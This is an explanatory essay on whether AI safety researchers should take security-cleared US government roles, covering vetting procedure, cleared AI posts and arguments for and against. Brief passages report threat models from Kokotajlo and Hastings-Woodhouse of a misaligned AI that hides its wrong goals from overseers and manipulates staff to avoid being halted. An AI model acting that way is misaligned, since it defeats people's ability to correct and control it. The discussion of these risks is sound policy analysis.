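# Whether AI safety researchers should seek security-cleared government roles

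## What a security clearance is and which AI roles need one

A security clearance is a government's finding that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. Some government decisions about advanced AI depend on such information, such as intelligence on foreign AI programmes, and only people with a clearance can take part in them. AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, usually face the question of whether to get a clearance when they are offered a cleared role, for example after publishing on AI risk for several years. A cleared role is a job, in government or at a contractor, laboratory or company, that requires a clearance.

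A researcher who took a cleared role would gain access to classified information and some chance of influencing what officials do with it. They would also take on lasting secrecy obligations, have less freedom to publish and criticise, and open years of their writing and friendships to official scrutiny. Some people in the field advise taking these roles, others advise staying outside government, and others look for ways to combine the two. The choice comes up mostly in the United States, but the United Kingdom is a useful comparison.

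### How the US process works

Nobody in the United States can apply for a clearance alone. A sponsor has to request it for a particular job, and the sponsor is either a federal agency or a cleared employer acting through one. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, in *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a reference sheet that RAND researchers wrote for the US government, divide the procedure into six steps:

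1. The agency makes a conditional job offer and, if the job needs it, sponsors the candidate for a clearance.
2. The candidate gives fingerprints and fills in a questionnaire. For a clearance this has long been Standard Form 86 (SF-86), which covers past addresses and employers, foreign travel and contacts, drug use and mental health, among much else.
3. The agency runs database checks on credit, identity, citizenship and criminal records. Some agencies then grant an interim clearance, which they can withdraw at any time.
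4. An investigator verifies the answers, collects records and, where the level demands it, interviews the candidate and people who know them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts more than 95 percent of these investigations.
5. An adjudicator, who is a trained government official, reads the file and decides. Some agencies also want a polygraph or a psychological examination.
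6. The new clearance holder enters continuous vetting.

The whole process commonly takes months. The holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement before seeing anything classified (Congressional Research Service, *Security Clearance Process*, 2023).

Continuous vetting automatically checks people against databases on foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime and similar matters for as long as they stay in the system. Clearance holders must also report changes in their own lives and behaviour by other people that could indicate a risk. Until recently, the government also repeated the full investigation every five to ten years. DCSA retired those reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Holders must still complete a new questionnaire every five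 years. DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) applies that interval to contractors' staff at every clearance level.

The White House budget office also approved the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire to replace the SF-86 in late 2023. Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86?* (2024) describes its new approach to marijuana, mental health and foreign connections. But the Performance Accountability Council counted only a little over 300 completed copies in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, and the target for using it in every case is September 2027. A researcher with a job offer in late 2026 should still expect to fill out the SF-86.

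### Levels and need to know

Executive Order 13526 sets three classification levels according to the harm a leak could do to national security: damage for Confidential information, serious damage for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Job notices often also mention Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), which is intelligence, typically about sources and methods, that agencies keep in separate compartments. SCI is not a fourth level, but a person with a Top Secret clearance needs further approval to access each compartment.

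Even with the right level of clearance, a person may see only the classified material that their job requires, a rule known as need to know. Walsh and colleagues list three conditions for access: an agency has found the person eligible, the sponsor has granted the clearance, and somebody has validated the person's need to know the specific information. The rule applies even to members of Congress, who need no clearance. Under government guidance quoted by the Congressional Research Service, they may see what their legislative work requires but have no general right to other classified material.

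About 5.4 million people were eligible for classified information or for a sensitive post in October 2022, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. That is too many for eligibility to mean membership of an inner circle. Aftergood reported in *Transforming Security Clearance Policy* (2021) that only about two-thirds of people with clearances had access to classified information in fiscal 2019, while the rest were only eligible for it.

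A safety researcher hired by an agency to test whether AI models help with biological weapons would read the classified biology that the tests require, but probably nothing about foreign data centres or what the President is told about the pace of AI. The particular post and the files that come with it therefore matter more in weighing an offer than the clearance level on the job notice, which is a poor guide to either.

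### The thirteen guidelines and the "whole person"

Adjudicators across the government apply one set of criteria, the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), also known as Security Executive Agent Directive 4 or SEAD 4. (Security Executive Agent is a title of the Director of National Intelligence.) The thirteen guidelines cover:

- A: allegiance to the United States; B: foreign influence; C: foreign preference; D: sexual behaviour; E: personal conduct; F: financial considerations; G: alcohol consumption; H: drug involvement and substance misuse; I: psychological conditions; J: criminal conduct; K: handling protected information; L: outside activities; M: use of information technology.

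Each guideline lists facts that may disqualify a person and facts that may ease the concern. Under the directive, the adjudicator then makes an overall common-sense judgement of the whole person, weighing favourable and unfavourable information together. For any conduct, the adjudicator considers nine factors, including how serious and how recent it was, the person's age at the time, whether they took part voluntarily, why they did it, and how likely they are to do it again. For example, drug use years ago at nineteen is less of a concern than drug use last month.

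The process is often forgiving. The Congressional Research Service notes that bad information under one guideline does not automatically lead to a denial, and an official can approve someone with a warning. But the directive requires adjudicators to resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so uncertainty counts against the applicant. Concerns under a single guideline can be enough for a refusal, even without a recent incident or a pattern. Lying on the form is a serious concern in itself, whatever the applicant was trying to hide.

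Agencies differ in the risks they accept, so one may deny a clearance to an applicant whose history another would tolerate. A refused applicant can appeal within the agency, but courts generally do not review the decision.

Published opinion is not a separate category in any of the thirteen guidelines. Adjudicators consider a person's writing when it falls under one of them, as advocating sabotage would under Guideline A.

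### Clearance, suitability and political vetting

Between a job offer and the first day at work, a candidate can face up to three separate decisions, made on different grounds. People often call the whole process "getting cleared."

A clearance decision determines whether a candidate may have access to secrets, while a suitability decision determines whether their character and conduct meet the standard for federal work. Officials decide suitability under a different rule, Part 731 of Title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which applies even to jobs that involve no classified material. (For contractors, and for posts outside the ordinary competitive civil service, the term is "fitness".) Some of these jobs are labelled "public trust" because misconduct in them could do unusual harm to government operations or public confidence. A public trust post gives no access to classified information,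 but the label is often mistaken for a clearance. The Alexander Hamilton Society's *Security Clearance Information*, a guide for students, lists it under clearances.

The job board Qureos reproduced a 2026 notice for a federal security-policy post, *Personnel Security Senior Policy Officer*, that lists US citizenship, a suitability or fitness determination, and the ability to obtain a Top Secret clearance as separate conditions. Agencies may also raise suitability concerns after hiring, and in June 2026 the Office of Personnel Management finalised a revision of Part 731 that clarifies how they may do so throughout a federal career.

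Political vetting checks whether an appointee suits the administration in power. None of the thirteen security clearance guidelines mentions party, and a perfect security file does not help an appointee pass political vetting.

Political appointees almost always need an affiliation with the party that holds the White House, according to *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the social-impact careers organisation 80,000 Hours. For many jobs, past ties to one party, including donations, effectively limit a person to that party. Appointees still face the other checks. The FBI investigates hundreds of Senate-confirmed nominees and the staff of the Executive Office of the President, and the sponsoring agency then adjudicates, according to *Ready to Serve*, the Center for Presidential Transition's guide for prospective appointees.

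A researcher can therefore pass the clearance and lose the job over a donation, or have the right politics and fail on finances.

### Which AI roles need a clearance

Clearance requirements depend on the position. Agencies designate each position by its risk and sensitivity, and that designation sets the level of vetting, as Knouff (2026) reminded them on behalf of the Office of Personnel Management in *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan*. Two people with the same title at the same institution may face different requirements, so the table shows only the usual requirements.

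| Employer | Clearance? | What decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National Security Council | Yes, normally Top Secret with SCI | Staff work with intelligence daily |
| Intelligence agencies | Yes | A condition of the final job offer |
| Department of Defense | Often | The sensitivity of the post |
| Energy Department laboratories | Varies | Whether the project involves classified matter or special nuclear material |
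| CAISI | Varies | Whether the testing draws on classified information |
| Congressional committees | Varies | The committee's subject and its allotment of clearances |
| Federally funded research centres | Varies | The contract |
| Think tanks | Usually no | Most work from public sources |
| AI companies | Usually no | Whether the employee works on a classified contract |

The intelligence agencies are the clearest case of employers that require a clearance. Their joint recruitment page, *Security Clearance Process*, requires every prospective employee to complete the process before a final offer. The work can be close to what safety researchers hope to influence. One notice, which a job board reposted as *Deputy National Intelligence Officer for Emerging & Disruptive Technologies*, describes an official who oversees National Intelligence Estimates on global science and technology and briefs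 senior customers on them.

The Energy Department, whose national laboratories house much of the government's supercomputing, issues "L" and "Q" authorisations, which George Washington University's *Security Clearance FAQ* equates roughly with Secret and Top Secret. The standards are the same because the department has adopted the SEAD 4 guidelines for access to classified matter and special nuclear material.

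It is less clear which roles need a clearance at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier AI models. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. 80,000 Hours locates clearance requirements mainly in the intelligence community, the Defense Department and certain national security positions, and does not single out Commerce. But testing whether a model can help with a weapon may depend on classified facts. Someone who designs public benchmarks could plausibly work without a clearance while a colleague on weapons-related tests could not, so applicants have to check each post's conditions.

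Congressional staff need a clearance to see classified information, although the members they work for do not. Each member's personal office gets at most two staff clearances, and committee staff hold most of the rest, according to ClearanceJobs' *The 411 on Congressional Security Clearances* (2023), which draws on research by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight (POGO). A clearance is far more useful to an adviser to the Intelligence or Armed Services committees than to one drafting consumer-protection rules for AI. It does not guarantee access to the relevant papers, however. POGO's *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* complains that agencies have classified information at ever more restrictive levels while the clearances generally available to staff have not kept pace.

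Research centres and AI companies follow the contractor route. The employer establishes that a particular employee needs classified access, then asks the government agency that issued the contract, which decides whether to start the clearance process. The employee then goes through the same procedure as a civil servant. A safety researcher at RAND or an AI company can therefore spend years on unclassified work and need a clearance only when a new project requires it.

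### Citizenship, and the British comparison

US security clearances generally go only to US citizens, so many researchers don't have the option of a cleared role. The Congressional Research Service describes one narrow exception, in which an agency with compelling reasons may give limited access to a non-citizen with special expertise if investigators can examine the previous ten years of the person's life. It would be risky for a permanent resident to rely on this exception, even with a strong publication record. Most federal jobs require citizenship even when they don't require a clearance. Many think tanks hire non-citizens, according to 80,000 Hours, and some congressional jobs are open to green card holders, though they are harder for them to get.

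In the United Kingdom, Security Check (SC) is the usual clearance for regular access to Secret material. Developed Vetting (DV), which is much more intrusive, is for regular access to Top Secret material. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, recruits more widely than the American rules would allow. A listing for a senior security engineer there, on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, encourages applicants of any nationality, takes visa status into account, and requires successful candidates to pass UK security clearance checks. The listing is an AI-generated summary and does not specify a clearance level, so it does not show whether a foreign researcher would get SC or DV.

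## The case for taking cleared roles

The argument for taking a cleared role combines five claims:

1. National security officials will make some of the most consequential decisions about AI.
2. Some of those decisions will rest on classified information.
3. Few of the people with access to that information understand the risks from advanced AI.
4. One informed person among them changes outcomes more than the same person could from outside.
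5. That person must already have a clearance when the decision arrives, because getting one takes months.

Much of the argument comes from Jason Matheny and Leopold Aschenbrenner, though neither made all five claims. In 2017, Matheny told an audience of effective altruists that they should consider government jobs, and explained why an outsider might want one. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good, and many AI safety researchers have ties to it. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government would soon take charge of the most advanced AI research and move it into secure facilities. If he is right, researchers who want to work in government have a reason to join soon.

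### Matheny's 2017 talk

When Matheny (2017) gave the talk, he directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. He held that post from 2015 to 2018, later worked in the Biden White House, and was running RAND by 2023, according to Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* (2023). He had started in global health and switched to engineered pandemics in 2002, the year scientists first built a virus from scratch. He considered researching such risks himself but thought others, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, would do it better, so he joined government to get money to them.

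He mainly argued that government jobs offered effective altruists "a lot of low-hanging fruit". He said they were "nowhere near the saturation point" and that agencies had trouble recruiting even for fairly junior positions with a high potential impact. People who could combine policy and technology were especially hard to find.

Matheny thought junior staff had far more influence than their titles suggest. He said that fairly junior people at the White House budget office influence multi-billion-dollar decisions, as do junior staff on the congressional appropriations committees. He calculated that a 10% chance of affecting a $10 billion decision is worth $1 billion in expectation.

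Matheny also described the programme managers at IARPA and similar agencies, who are typically in their thirties, have spent a few years in a laboratory, and usually stay in government for no more than five years. Each has tens of millions of dollars to spend on a technical problem. One of them, the biologist John Julias, had more than $50 million for Fun GCAT, a programme to develop better ways of screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Matheny said this was much more than he could have expected to earn in his lifetime.

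Matheny was recruiting, and his 10% was only an illustration. His calculation also counts the money a person might influence, not the good they would do. If their advice would make a $10 billion programme 5% more effective, a 10% chance of getting it accepted would be worth $50 million. That is still a great deal for one junior official, although the next person hired might have given the same advice.

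The talk is also a better argument for government work than for clearances, which Matheny did not discuss. Some of his examples, such as the Food and Drug Administration, mostly don't involve secrets, and he said that contractors and think tanks could also influence government. The case for a cleared role therefore depends on how much AI decisions involve classified information.

### Who decides, and on what information

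Matheny pointed out that only governments decide whether to go to war and which weapons to field. Since then, US security agencies have also taken on more of AI policy. In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) Clayton's job includes planning responses to AI-enabled threats, according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, wants access to "all" AI models and has a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme, as DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). In October 2026 the agency's Super Intelligence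 Security Center joined other agencies in advising organisations on how to handle AI incidents (NSA, 2026).

But companies still decide what to train and release. In a September accord with Trump, AI companies promised to monitor their models with internal teams and outside auditors. They planned to have both in place by the end of 2026 and to convene an independent oversight committee by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). In November the Justice Department set up a task force to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said development would "continue to be powered by American innovators", according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

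A researcher who mainly wants to stop the release of a dangerous model may have more influence at the company developing it. This narrows the case for a cleared role to other decisions, such as how to respond to an AI-enabled attack, how far to trust AI in weapons, and what to do about foreign AI programmes.

Classified information probably matters most for understanding foreign programmes. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) studies how the US government could safely run a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans in all cognitive areas. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists came to blame the project's lack of caution on inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress. An AI project could make the same mistake about China. Think tanks can track some foreign progress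 from public sources, such as data on chip supply chains and research publications, but the rest requires intelligence agencies.

People can learn a lot about AI progress from public evidence. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, US technology shares plunged. Yet later analysis suggested that anyone outside government could have predicted the model's performance by simply extrapolating existing trends.

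Researchers without a clearance cannot check intelligence reports. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because safety measurements look ambiguous, while intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. An uncleared researcher could help with the measurements, but only someone who had read the reports could question whether they justified skipping the delay. Researchers have much less need of classified information for other questions, such as how to make AI systems safe.

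### Whether one informed person matters

Aschenbrenner also wrote that there was "no crack team coming to handle this" and that perhaps a few hundred people in the world realised what was about to happen (both quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). Neither he nor Matheny counted people in cleared roles. Aschenbrenner's figure also includes only people who shared his expectations, so it leaves out any official who knew the subject well but disagreed with him.

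His estimate is also old, and the government has paid much more attention to AI since. But new offices need people who know the subject, and a technical background may not be enough. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. CAISI, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has an annual budget of $10 million and no permanent head, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. A shortage of expertise among cleared officials is plausible, but none of these figures measures it.

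Even people with expertise and access may not be able to change a decision. In 1945 a panel of four physicists advised the Interim Committee, which advised the President on nuclear energy. The physicists were not full members, and their recommendations were not binding. Many other Manhattan Project scientists disagreed with the panel about using the bomb against Japan. Some of them objected in the Franck Report and the Szilard Petition, but the United States still dropped the bombs.

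CAISI's staff could face a milder version of this problem. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and its officials have been told to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press. Critics fear the administration will alter or mute its findings, while others hope the arrangement will bring the centre more prominence and money.

The case for taking a cleared role is most convincing when the job includes control over money, tests or approvals, because influence depends heavily on the authority that comes with a post. Matheny's programme managers, for example, could spend their budgets with great freedom, so they did not have to persuade a superior at every step. A clearance is worth much less in a purely advisory job, and someone in such a job might have more influence outside government.

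### Why the clearance comes first

Aschenbrenner compared the government's likely reaction to AI with its reaction to Covid. In early March 2020 few officials took the disease seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars. If an AI crisis moves that quickly, a vetting process that takes months will exclude most newcomers.

The government could still bring in outside experts when it needs them. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting members of an AGI project's oversight board from CAISI and from independent safety organisations such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI. Agencies can also grant interim clearances. A prominent researcher at one of these organisations might do best to keep publishing and wait for the government to ask for their help.

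Most researchers are not prominent enough to rely on that. One of the paper's models for the board is a body that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities and has at most five members. Someone who arrived in the middle of a crisis would also have to learn the procedures and win the trust of officials who already knew each other.

A clearance comes with a particular job, so researchers can't get one in advance in case they need it later. In practice, being ready means taking a relevant cleared job now and hoping the timing works out. Matheny suggested stints of two or five years. A researcher who served for two years from early 2027 would already have left if the decisive moment came in 2030.

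### Forecasts of a government AI project

In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected AI to improve until scientists, executives and officials agreed that AGI was close. He also expected a frightening demonstration along the way, such as AI helping novices make biological weapons or hacking critical systems. The leading companies would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure location. The government would not have to own the companies, and he thought its relationship with them might resemble the Defense Department's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

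One of his main reasons was espionage. *Situational Awareness* cites a security expert's estimate that China could probably steal a company's AGI if that were its top priority, even after a private crash programme to improve security. Getting the probability below 10% would more or less require a government project. All research staff would work in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building secured for handling intelligence, and would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and much less freedom to leave. A safety researcher without a clearance would then lose access to the most advanced models as well as to policy meetings.

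Little of this had happened by late 2026. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) checked the predictions against events up to 21 May. Most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts had come true, had gained supporting evidence or were on track. But the companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act, which gives it powers over private industry, to start such a project. Dubach calls the political verdict provisional because some deadlines run to 2027–28 or later. Nationalisation was still only a demand in October, when Ackerman (2026) argued for it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

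In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year's work on the problem, warns that such a project would not be easy to set up and secure. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

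Aschenbrenner expected the government to be late. He noted that the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 after Einstein's 1939 letter to the President, and that the full-scale bomb effort did not begin until December 1941. The lack of a government project in late 2026 is therefore consistent with his prediction but doesn't support it.

Under a rival forecast, soft nationalisation, the government will tighten its control of AI companies step by step without taking them over. It could start with mandatory reports and inspections, then place permanent liaisons inside companies, demand seats on their boards, or require approval for large training runs. People who expect this think a takeover is unlikely because some of the companies are worth more than $1 trillion and would resist it in court. Officials also tend to credit private competition for America's lead, and can get most of what they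 want with milder measures.

Events in 2026 fit this forecast better, although the main testing programme and the companies' promises are still voluntary. The two forecasts overlap, since Aschenbrenner also allowed for a contractual arrangement. For a safety researcher, the important difference is whether access to the most advanced research becomes restricted for security reasons.

### What a government project would ask of safety staff

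Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a centralised project is likely or desirable. The paper proposes seven safety features, drawing on interviews with experts, and several of them would give cleared safety staff specific duties and powers:

- **Reporting:** Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a capability on a list of dangerous ones.
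- **Halting a training run:** Even junior technical staff could stop a run if they suspected an extreme and imminent risk. A designated colleague would carry out the halt, and would stay away from the model so that it could not manipulate them. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.
- **Dissent:** Staff could take a safety disagreement to an expert panel, through a representative if they wanted to stay anonymous, and could appeal against the result.
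- **Safety cases:** Before training a model, using it internally or giving it more access, teams would have to present evidence to a board of technical experts that the step was safe. The board would have legal power to refuse.
- **Audit and risk estimates:** One team would look for failures in the project's safety methods, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage.

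Work on verifying international AI agreements could take place outside the core project, under less stringent clearance requirements.

These powers go far beyond those the four physicists had in 1945, but Congress would have to pass a law to give them to the board. It is also unclear how far existing whistleblower law would protect staff who raised concerns. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed the rules would probably have to pause. Safety staff would then have to defend the pause to leaders who had probably started the project to beat China. Somebody would need to write the rules before that pressure began, which is perhaps the best reason for safety researchers to be in government early.

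### Which forecasts the case needs

The case for a cleared role depends on officials there making important AI decisions using classified information while the researcher is in the job, and on the researcher having some say in those decisions. This is a more modest forecast than Aschenbrenner's Manhattan Project for AI, and the case could hold even if companies kept control of development. Matheny argued much of it seven years before Aschenbrenner's forecast. The security agencies' growing role makes it fairly likely that officials will make such decisions around some posts, but the researcher's influence depends on the post's authority and on who is in charge.

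Soft nationalisation would probably create more cleared roles, but also more government AI jobs that need no clearance, such as drafting licensing rules. Some researchers could then gain influence without accepting lifelong secrecy.

Aschenbrenner's forecast matters for the stronger claims that researchers without a clearance will be unable to work on the most advanced models and that they should get one before 2028. Anyone who takes a cleared job only for those reasons is betting that the project he forecasts will happen, though there was little public sign of it in late 2026.

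## The case for staying uncleared and speaking publicly

A researcher can expect the government to play a large part in advanced AI and still decide not to join it. Public pressure may influence a government more than one extra official would, and open criticism may catch mistakes that a small closed group misses. Inside government, a respected safety researcher might also do harm by making a programme look more careful than it is or by speeding up its military work, and then be unable to explain why they left.

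Two former OpenAI researchers come closest to making this case. Daniel Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Kokotajlo was writing about AI companies that keep their best systems secret, and Coxon about the race between those companies. Neither was writing about security clearances, so their arguments apply to cleared jobs only in part.

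### Older doubts about government careers

An older objection is that governments may not become leading actors in AI development at all. One questioner raised it in an online discussion with Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance. The questioner argued that governments had to master nuclear technology to get nuclear weapons, but can buy AI weapons from contractors. Most other competition between countries is economic, and a government gains more economically by investing in domestic AI firms than by building its own AI.

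The questioner also doubted the argument that government careers are attractive if AI could cause or prevent a catastrophic war. Effective altruists seemed to have come up with this argument as an extra reason to work on AI, rather than by asking how best to prevent wars.

Garfinkel still felt fairly positive about these careers. Even if private companies kept doing most of the research, he expected governments to become much more active once serious security threats emerged. He added that private actors cannot, on their own, impose binding safety rules, make international agreements or put truly enormous sums into research.

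Companies still build the most advanced models, but the US government now intervenes in their release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies for access to new models up to 30 days before release, under a testing framework that is still confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The same month, the government let companies and agencies use Anthropic's Mythos model after first blocking it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, Zimmermann (2026) reported in *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*.

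The claim that governments won't matter is now a much weaker reason to dismiss government careers. But so far, binding rules have come from the states. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) reports that Illinois requires independent safety audits of frontier models, while a bipartisan federal framework has stalled. Researchers can help write state laws, or campaign for them, without a clearance.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secret AGI

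Kokotajlo (2025), in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, sees a good chance that a company will train AGI before the end of the decade. He guesses that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after developing it, and expects them to hide AGI for longer because their leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down. He also thinks secrecy would be easier than in earlier projects because AI would do much of the research, so fewer people would need to know.

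He expects the company to tell the President, for a cynical reason. If it hid the project from the President and an employee blew the whistle, the White House might close the project. A President who was already involved would instead see the whistleblower as a traitor. Once involved, the White House would hesitate to bring in outside experts because any of them might leak.

A few dozen people would have to find out whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to act on. They might have to choose, for example, whether to retrain a system so that people could monitor its thinking, even though this would take time and money and make the system less powerful.

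The first of two harms Kokotajlo names is loss of control. Developers can fail to give an AI the goals they intended, and the AI may then try to stop people from noticing and fixing the problem. Once AI systems are more capable than people and have wide permissions, a single failure of this kind could be catastrophic, and Kokotajlo expects hurried development to produce at least a few. He thinks the small group would most likely end up with a misaligned AI that it believed was aligned, perhaps because its members would not want to think they had been taking huge risks.

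The second harm is concentration of power, which could happen even if the AI did exactly what its developers wanted. The same few people could use it to take over the US government. They might also be tempted to do something less extreme, such as ask the AI how to avoid a trial for their earlier reckless decisions.

Kokotajlo used to think openness was dangerous because it would intensify the race to AGI. He changed his mind when he concluded that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China would probably find out through spying. The Manhattan Project, he points out, stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He proposes that:

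- the heads of AI companies publicly promise not to train AGI in secret;
- companies publish their best internal test results once their models pass a set level;
- at least 10,000 outside researchers get monitored access to every model a company is still using internally;
- companies publish their safety cases and let employees criticise them in public without prior approval.

The models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, would stay secret. Kokotajlo estimates that 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would go into examining the safety cases and looking for misalignment. The same small group would make the decisions, but it would hear from a much wider range of people first. He is less confident in these proposals than in his diagnosis.

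### Replies to Kokotajlo, and what they mean for a career

One of the best replies in the comments is that openness would help rival American companies, which probably spy on each other less than the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Published results would show competitors which research directions work and help them raise money. Another commenter answered that a rule for all companies should be judged by its overall effect, which depends on whether a company with a longer lead would spend more on safety. People in the industry would mostly know what was happening anyway, but without credible sources the public could dismiss it as hype. A participant in the exchange gave a 2–20% chance that public pressure would, on balance, reduce safety spending.

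Another commenter doubted that openness would spread power, because whoever chooses the AI's goals would hold the power and there is no reliable way to combine all of humanity's preferences into those goals. If this is right, publicity might help people detect a misaligned AI but would do little to prevent the concentration of power.

The essay is mostly about policy. Kokotajlo asks companies and governments to be more transparent, but doesn't ask researchers to refuse cleared jobs. His scenario could even be a reason to take one. If only a few dozen people will check whether the AI is safe, one more competent person among them could matter a great deal, while outsiders will have no model to test and no safety case to criticise.

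Somebody has to campaign for the openness Kokotajlo wants, and that is easier without secrecy obligations. His essay also gives anyone considering a closed group a reason to ask whether they would resist the pressures he expects to distort its judgement. But it offers little support for staying out to a researcher who has no plan to campaign and no prospect of outside access to the models.

### Lending credibility and helping the race

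Before he resigned, Coxon considered moving to a safety job at Anthropic but decided against it because "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race", according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. The same worry applies to a government programme, where officials could point to a respected safety researcher as evidence that they were being careful, even if the researcher had no power to change anything.

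The objection that joining a government programme lends it credibility is serious for well-known people. A famous researcher on an advisory board could lend a lot of credibility, while a junior analyst in a classified office lends almost none because hardly anyone knows they are there. Famous researchers may also have more influence inside, so they should find out before joining whether they could stop or change anything.

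Secrecy makes it harder for safety researchers to correct the false reassurance their presence can give. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon while keeping his job. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Anyone who had read this would be unlikely to find his presence there reassuring. An official who disagreed with a classified programme could not make their concerns public so easily.

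A cleared role might also speed up military uses of AI, because research that makes an AI system more reliable also makes it more useful as a weapon. Kokotajlo's first example of what people would want from a secret AGI is that the military would want to win the next war. Trump describes AI as a contest with China that has a winner, a loser and no "second place", according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

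A cleared researcher who makes a military AI system more reliable could do harm by bringing deployment forward, if the military is waiting for a reliable system. If the military would use an unreliable one anyway, the researcher makes an accident less likely. A cleared official might also help slow the AI race by checking fears about rivals against intelligence reports. Coxon, who could not do this, complained that people used excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster.

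### Leaving and explaining why

Chris Fall, the head of CAISI, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and nobody gave a reason (Collins 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). Coxon left Anthropic after four months and explained why in a long series of posts, in interviews and later in testimony. He left before any of his equity vested, so he could say he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

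Secrecy may have had nothing to do with Fall's silence. But someone who resigned over a classified report could not describe its contents, and the public would have to take their word that the report was alarming.

This matters less if the warning doesn't depend on secret facts, and Coxon's largely didn't. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He worried about the corners that companies would have to cut as the pressure grew. A former official could make much the same argument but might have to submit the text for review first.

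### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Events in 2026 give some idea of what speaking publicly can achieve. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government. According to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Financial Express reported in *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk'* that the number of signatories had reached 1,293 within days.

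*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a signed statement, warned that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, the statement asked the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

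OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the letter's wide support partly to this narrow request, which people could back without believing it was time to slow down or taking a particular view of the danger. He also quotes a rough count in which 9.8% of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI, and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind.

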